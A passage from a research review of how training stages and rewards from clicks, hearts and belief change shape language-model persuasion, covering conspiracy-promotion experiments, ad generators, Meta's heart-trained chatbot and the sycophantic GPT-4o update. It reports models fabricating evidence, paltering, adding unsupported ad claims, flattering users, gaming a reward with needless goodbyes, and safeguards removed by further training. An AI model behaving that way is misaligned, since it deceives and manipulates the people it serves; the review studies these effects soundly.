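Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, obtained a different result for SFT. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages and tested the output of each stage on 835 Americans. Each participant read texts on ten political questions, such as whether the United States should add seats to the Supreme Court, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after each text. The models tailored the texts to the participant's age, politics, stated values and other details. A control group read neutral texts, and another group read texts by GPT-4.

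Dalmiere and colleagues first trained their model with SFT on conspiracy websites, then with SFT on claims paired with arguments, from the Anthropic dataset that Chang and colleagues also used. Unlike Chang and colleagues, they do not mention removing the deliberately deceptive arguments, so their model may have learned from those too.

The third stage was preference optimisation with IPO. The dataset records how far each argument changed a reader's rating of the claim. The researchers paired arguments for the same claim when their effects differed by more than two rating points, and treated the more effective argument as the preferred one. This is the only objective in the experiment that compares texts by their measured effect on people.

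| What participants read | Participants | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 156 | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy SFT | 164 | 0.103 |
| The same model after persuasive SFT | 175 | 0.178 |
| The same model after persuasive SFT and IPO | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Persuasive SFT raised the average change by nearly three-quarters, a gain of 0.30 standard deviations (Cohen's d). IPO added 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. But with about 175 people in each group, the true effect of IPO could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.24, and Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not establish that the two models are equally persuasive.

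The IPO stage may have changed the model too little. Its learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, was between a tenth and a thousandth of the rates the researchers tried for persuasive SFT. Low rates are normal for preference optimisation, but the researchers did not measure how far each stage moved the model. They also chose their training settings by having another language model judge whether the output was coherent, not whether it was persuasive. The preference pairs came from arguments that the model had already been trained to imitate over ten passes, so they contained little that was new.

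The gain from SFT is also hard to generalise to an ordinary assistant. The starting model was a version of Llama whose maker had removed much of its tendency to refuse requests. It still refused instructions to be more persuasive, and the researchers used the conspiracy training partly to overcome this. The baseline for persuasive SFT was therefore a model that had learned to write like a conspiracy website. Training it on well-organised arguments might have improved its texts mostly by reversing the effects of the conspiracy training. A control model trained on the same amount of clear but unpersuasive prose would have tested this.

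The starting model may also explain why SFT worked here and not in the British experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues started from models that could already hold a normal conversation and were instructed to persuade. A model learns more from examples of persuasive writing when it can't already write persuasively.

GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, even with a persuasive prompt and each participant's profile, which is a reason for caution about the whole experiment. In the British experiments, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their analysis, and a supplementary one conflicts with the averages above. It estimates that, for people with a typical initial attitude, the IPO model was clearly less persuasive than the SFT model and GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than the neutral text. In a randomised experiment,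 those estimates should be close to the simple differences between groups, which are almost zero, so the main comparisons are safer to rely on.

The researchers did not check whether any of the texts were true, so the study cannot show whether persuasive SFT made the model more or less honest than the conspiracy-trained version.

### Whether persuasion needs falsehoods

Rewarding persuasion would always reward deception if a model could persuade people only by deceiving them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how much falsehoods contribute to persuasion when the conclusion is usually false. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and 91% of the theories were rated false in fact-checking. A model then argued for or against the theory.

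The first study used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed by further training, the second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale and the share of the model's claims that an automated fact-check rated as clearly false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguing for | Belief after arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
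|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The truthfulness instruction cut the model's effect on belief by almost two-thirds when it promoted conspiracies, and barely changed its effect when it argued against them. In about 15% of the conversations meant to promote a theory, the model stopped doing so, often because presenting accurate facts led it to argue against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, the model still argued for the theory but was only 64% as effective as the standard model. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall reduction largely to the reversals. However, their averages imply that the reversals and the weaker persuasion each contributed about half, since belief would have risen by roughly 8 points without the reversals,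 instead of 4.6.

Even a truthful model therefore kept well over half of its ability to promote theories that were nearly all false, which it could do by paltering, or misleading with true statements. In the quarter of conversations where the standard model's claims were most accurate, belief rose by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average across all its conversations. People may have named more defensible theories in those conversations, so this is only suggestive evidence that the truthfulness instruction weakened the model partly by making it more cautious, and not just by removing lies.

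In the first two rows, removing GPT-4o's safeguards raised its rate of false claims when arguing against conspiracies from 4.5% to 11.8%, but did not make those arguments more persuasive. The rows come from separate studies with separately recruited participants, so small differences in persuasion could have gone unnoticed. The result still matches the British finding that additional inaccuracies did not increase persuasion.

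The fourth study explicitly allowed newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracies by 23.2 points, and 40.7% of its claims were false. Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 points, with 88.6% false, and Grok 4 by 20.9 points, with 82.1% false. Of these three, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most persuasive and made the smallest share of false claims. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

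These results imply that penalizing false claims, as Wei and colleagues did in their prosecutor's reward, would remove only some of the gain from misleading people. A model that palters, meaning it misleads with true statements, would avoid the penalty. Abdulhai and colleagues' measure of the listener's beliefs would be better suited to detecting this.

Rewarding people's approval would not have solved the problem in this setting, because it would have favoured the side that agreed with their suspicions. In the first study, participants said the model that promoted the conspiracy made stronger arguments (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), gave more new information and was more collaborative, and they rated the two sides as about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues think this may be because participants already found their theories partly credible, so a model that argued against those theories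 challenged their judgement.

### Where people and simulated audiences differ

Both kinds of audience seem to reward specific detail, and in both cases models that gave more detail also made more errors. In El and Zou's small human test, people chose the trained model's pitches about as often as the simulated shoppers had.

Rewarding belief change also reduced accuracy in both studies. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors fabricated far more evidence, and the British reward model slightly lowered the accuracy of the Llama models' claims. But the training was very different. GRPO changed the prosecutors' weights, and their juror had instructions to believe them. The British reward model left the Llama models' weights unchanged, and participants were free to doubt them.

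People were much harder to persuade than simulated jurors. Wei and colleagues' trained prosecutors moved even the stubborn simulated juror by 86 points, while the 500 most persuasive British conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, or 26.1 among those who had initially disagreed with the policy. The questions differ, since a political opinion rests on years of experience and the juror knew nothing about the defendant. But a reward based on such a juror would be a misleading measure of how persuasive a model had become.

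*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* found that people give more weight than models do to novelty and emotional engagement. The British results support the finding about novelty, because the instructions that worked best asked for facts that were new to the person. They count against the finding about emotion, at least for political conversations with an AI, because stories and moral appeals did no better than the basic instructions, and in some cases did worse.

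Information about the individual also mattered less with real people than with simulated users. Williams and colleagues' model used notes on simulated users to decide whom to mislead. In the British experiments, telling the models or the reward model about participants' age, politics and initial opinions added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point. These findings are compatible because Williams and colleagues built their simulated users to respond in opposite ways to the same reply, whereas most people seem to respond to a political argument in broadly similar ways. The British sample could also include a few highly vulnerable people without their noticeably affecting the average.

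Real audiences can also learn that a model has misled them. When Costello and colleagues told participants in the first study about the deception and had another model rebut the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Participants received the correction immediately, which rarely happens outside an experiment.

Which response the reward measures can matter as much as the audience. In the fourth study, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguing against the theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguing for it raised that share by at most 8.8 points, and the increase was not statistically significant for any of the four models, even though three of them substantially raised private belief. Costello and colleagues suggest that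 people are more careful about what they say in public, where being wrong can damage their reputation. Training on what people are willing to repeat under their own names might therefore favour accurate persuasion more than training on what they privately believe. However, the posts were never published, and liking someone else's post carries less risk than writing one.

Finally, people can end a conversation early or change their minds back later. The British participants stayed for an average of seven turns, although they would have received the same basic payment for stopping after two. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have such long political conversations outside a study. If people had shorter ones, the effect would be smaller, since conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than single messages from the same models. When the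 researchers contacted participants again a month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The simulated shoppers, voters and jurors respond at once and are never asked again, so a reward based on their responses is the same whether a change of mind lasts or fades within a day.

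## Systems trained on clicks and reactions and released to the public

Companies that run advertising platforms and chatbots can record what millions of people click or react to, train a model on those records, and test the new model on randomly chosen customers. This gives much better evidence of what people respond to than a simulated shopper can, but most of these companies' studies do not check whether the resulting text is true.

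### Ad text trained on clicks

Meta offers Facebook advertisers a tool in which a language model suggests variations of their ad text, and they choose up to five versions to run. The tool's first models were trained with SFT on ads that a larger model or human writers had rewritten following instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, which Meta made by training the newer of these models further on clicks.

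The reward came from older ads for which advertisers had tried several human-written texts with the same image and target audience. Within each pair of texts, the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) counted as better. A reward model trained on about 7 million pairs picked the better text in roughly 57% of unfamiliar pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, so real clicks are a noisy guide to wording. PPO then trained the ad writer to score well on this reward model, with penalties for length and for moving away from the reference model. Too many training steps made the text irrelevant or repetitive, so the researchers used a second reward model and a small number of human ratings to choose a version of the ad writer.

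For ten weeks in early 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (95% interval from under 1% to about 13%), at about 3.3% of views compared with 3.1%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their ads. Meta's delivery system favours the best-performing variations, so some of the extra clicks may come from having more texts to choose from.

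The study did not measure deceptive or emotive wording, although its data would have allowed this. Each suggestion starts from an ad the advertiser wrote, so a checker could count the claims that appear only in the suggestion and compare the two groups. The advertiser's approval offers some protection, because a shop knows whether it accepts free returns. But the shop may also benefit from an exaggeration that attracts customers.

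Rewarding only clicks is riskier than rewarding purchases in one respect, because a false offer that draws a click is rewarded even if the person then discovers the truth on the shop's own page and leaves. Jiang and colleagues describe purchases as the true goal, but purchases were too rare to train on.

In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba compared different algorithms by training models on the same clicks from real shoppers. El and Zou did not make this comparison with their simulated shoppers. The Alibaba researchers generated five titles for each of 200,000 products and tested them against human-written titles for two weeks. They then trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on the results and tested the models' titles on a million other products.

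| Method | Products whose new title beat the human-written one | Change in click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no training on clicks | 41.0% | −9.8% |
| Imitating the style of a proven title | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| SFT on each product's most-clicked winning title | 52.3% | +0.9% |
| DPO | 56.0% | +3.5% |
| DPO, weighted by the size and reliability of the gain | 60.2% | +4.8% |

SFT on the most-clicked titles is rejection fine-tuning with real people making the selection. DPO gained almost four times as much, but the two methods also differed in their training data. DPO learned from every new title that had won, while SFT used only the best one for each product. DPO also treated the human-written title as the worse text in every pair, so it could improve partly by avoiding the merchants' habit of stuffing titles with keywords. The study also did not match optimisation pressure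 between the two methods. When Alibaba used the weighted version across the whole platform, it beat the human-written titles by 1.1%.

The model's instructions prohibited fabricating prices, promotions, shipping terms or endorsements, but Chen and colleagues do not report how often the model followed this rule. They complain that human-written titles "often lack persuasive elements such as emotional hooks", and in some of their examples the trained model adds such elements. A merchant had advertised a heated knee massager as "targeted joint care", and the trained model's title began "Finally Found an Efficient Heated Knee Wrap!", which sounds like a satisfied customer although no customer wrote it. Other titles became more factual, such as one for a toothbrush that moved the waterproof rating to the front. The paper publishes too few examples to establish which kind of change was more common.

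### An advertising model with and without a check on its claims

An older study did measure unsupported claims. In *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021) trained a small language model to write ads for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They first used SFT on about 6 million advertiser-written ads, then reinforcement learning with a reward from a second model that predicted whether people would click.

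The researchers expected this reward to encourage attractive phrases such as "free shipping" and "official site" even where they did not apply. So they listed such phrases and subtracted a penalty when a generated ad used one that appeared in neither the advertiser's web page nor the advertiser's own ad. For comparison, they trained another version without the penalty. The results below are for ads generated without the user's search query.

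| Training | Predicted click rate | Ads with an unsupported phrase from the list |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.290 | 7.4% |
| SFT, then clicks without the penalty | 0.357 | 84.0% |
| SFT, then clicks with the penalty | 0.312 | 0.5% |

Without the penalty, almost every ad contained words such as "official" and "free", even though both reinforcement learning versions also earned reward for resembling the human-written ads. When the model could see the search query, the unsupported share was 14.0% after SFT, 89.2% after reinforcement learning without the penalty, and 4.2% after reinforcement learning with it.

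The click predictor was trained on real ads, and shops that advertised "free shipping" usually offered it. People click on such ads, so the phrase raised the predicted click rate. The predictor's input included the web page, but few of the ads it was trained on misdescribed their pages. Training therefore did little to make it score a false offer lower than a true one, as the indifference argument assumes.

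Wang and colleagues built their list from the words and phrases that most raised the predicted click rate, so the 84% figure counts the claims the reward was most likely to encourage and does not estimate how many ads contained lies. An offer could also be genuine even if it was missing from the web page. Still, the rise from 7.4% is very large, and the penalty reversed it without a change to the algorithm. The courtroom experiment found the same pattern with simulated jurors, though its penalty removed a smaller share of the misconduct.

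Here too, making the ads more honest reduced predicted clicks, as the penalty removed about two-thirds of the gain. The actual loss may be smaller, because the click predictor was never trained on how people respond when every ad promises something free. Microsoft deployed the version with the penalty, so Wang and colleagues have no real click rate for the version without it.

The penalty also covers only the phrases on its list. Human judges rated 94.8% of the penalised model's ads accurate, compared with 93.4% after SFT. About 5% of the penalised model's ads still had some inaccuracy, ten times the share with an unsupported phrase from the list. In *Natural Language Generation for Advertising*, Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang (2023) cite a rate of 5 to 10% for texts with unsupported information from another system designed to attract clicks. Without that system's rate before training on clicks,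 the figure does not show whether the training was responsible.

AdLlama and Alibaba's title writer are much larger than the model behind the Bing ads, and may stick more closely to the information advertisers give them. But their rewards include no term for accuracy, so only checking the texts they generate could confirm this.

### Heart reactions to Meta's chatbot

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then used it to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

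They combined the hearts with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, both based on trained annotators' judgments. Despite the paper's title, the method is close to rejection fine-tuning, repeated for about 10,000 steps with four replies to choose from and a KL penalty to limit drift.

Han and colleagues trained three versions with the same model, algorithm and kind of reward, varying only the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They then randomly assigned real users to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The study is a rare test of optimisation pressure on real users.

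| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose roughly in proportion to the weight. The aggressive version gained about three more hearts per 10,000 replies. The paper's p-value of 0.034 for the moderate version's gain assumes that every prompt is independent, but one enthusiastic user can give many hearts, so that gain might not be statistically significant under a stricter test. The evidence for the aggressive version's gain is much stronger.

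The replies became more emotive. A sentiment classifier rated them as more positive, and Han and colleagues noticed more cheerfulness and more exclamation marks. The average length hardly changed. When a user expressed gratitude, the original version replied "No worries, take care!" A reply that scored higher for hearts wished the user "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, where people may want a warm reply.

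Stories and moral appeals did not make models more persuasive in the British political conversations. Readers can still enjoy an affectionate reply that doesn't change their minds, so rewarding models for heart reactions can favour emotional language that rewarding them for changing beliefs would not.

The model also learned to say goodbye to users who weren't leaving. Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. In one exchange with the aggressive version, the user typed gibberish several times and the model said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that gave hearts no weight.

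Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking (raising the score without doing what it is meant to measure) only in the aggressive version, because they saw no repeated farewells in the moderate one. But the moderate version already used "bye" almost three times as often as the original, and this rise made up more than half of the total increase from the original to the aggressive version. Counting a word can reveal a habit before it becomes absurd enough to notice when reading a selection of conversations.

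These farewells may work against the purpose of the reward. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. A model that ends conversations early could receive more hearts but lose users. The paper does not report whether people in the three groups kept using the chatbot.

Helpfulness fell steadily as the weight on hearts rose. The paper reports drops of 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but these percentages mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. If the scores keep the scale on which the helpfulness model was trained, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original version's reply about 56% of the time. They would prefer the original's reply to the moderate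 version's about 52% of the time.

Some of that loss in helpfulness may have little to do with which responses get hearts. Adding a third objective leaves a smaller share of the training for the other two, and Han and colleagues describe a fixed budget for optimisation. Training another version with the same weight on a harmless objective, such as correct spelling, would show how much helpfulness falls just from adding a third objective.

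Violations rose by similar amounts in both versions, so the safety results do not show a clear dose effect. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, so training for hearts favours complying with harmful requests, though the separate safety reward seems to have contained most of this. Accuracy was less protected, as the researchers found that the heart predictor was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. They report no test of sycophancy or false claims. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, SFT on warmer wording alone made models less accurate, so a shift towards warmth is a good reason to run such a test.

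### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

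The heart reward made Meta's chatbot more cheerful, whereas the GPT-4o update sometimes intensified bad moods. Both effects can please users, since a grateful user may like a blessing and an angry one may like being told that the anger is justified.

OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It said these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the changes also weakened its primary reward signal. A new reward can therefore cause harm both by favouring agreeable replies and by weakening the objectives that discourage them. Neither this update nor Meta's experiment separates the two effects.

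OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its second explanation was more cautious. According to *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*, the company said that efforts to "better incorporate user feedback, memory, and fresher data" could have helped tip the balance towards sycophancy. In that statement, OpenAI did not single out the thumbs data or claim that these changes were the whole explanation.

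Each of the other changes could plausibly matter. Memory gives a model information about the person it is talking to, and Williams and colleagues' chatbot used such information to select which users to mislead. Fresher data could change the style the model imitates. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to compare versions of the update that each left out one change, as Meta compared versions with different weights on hearts.

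OpenAI's offline evaluations before the release did not catch the model's sycophancy, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. Human testers had instructions about tone and style but not sycophancy, and some felt the model was slightly "off". But people rated the update well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users, and this persuaded OpenAI to release it.

Those A/B tests were a poor check on a model trained to win approval because they also measured approval, as did the first ratings from Liang and colleagues' human shoppers. The testers' vague discomfort was a better warning, but a company that delayed every release over such a feeling would also delay many harmless ones.

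OpenAI promised to refine its training and standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to add safeguards for honesty. In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe said that using any thumbs-up data is risky, because he doubts that anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong. Meta's results partly support him, since side effects appeared even at the lower weight. They also suggest that the size of the weight matters, because the moderate version lost much less helpfulness than the aggressive one.

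### What outsiders can compare

People outside these companies can test a finished assistant, but usually not the versions that came before it. A study of 11 assistants, published in *Science* in March 2026, found that they affirmed users about 49% more often than people did. Excessive agreement is therefore not limited to one withdrawn update.

Users' ratings, paid annotators' preferences and polite example answers can all teach a model to agree too readily, and developers combine several of these in a single product. So comparing assistants with people cannot identify which fine-tuning objective produced the difference. That would require testing the same assistant before and after each stage of training.

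The companies have those earlier versions, and so far they have supplied most of the evidence about what changed from one version to the next. The heart-reaction study lists only authors from Meta's generative AI group, and all of the AdLlama study's authors were current or former Meta employees. Alibaba's researchers say business reasons prevent them from releasing their data. Murakami and colleagues' 2023 survey of ad-writing systems selected 24 papers, only three of which came from purely academic researchers.

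None of the three click and reaction studies from 2025 includes an outside audit of the texts. Such an audit would not require the model's weights or any user's identity. For AdLlama, an auditor could compare how often the two models fabricate using only a random sample of advertisers' original ads and both models' suggestions for them. For Meta's chatbot, an auditor could put the same factual questions to all three versions, including questions from users who are angry or mistaken.
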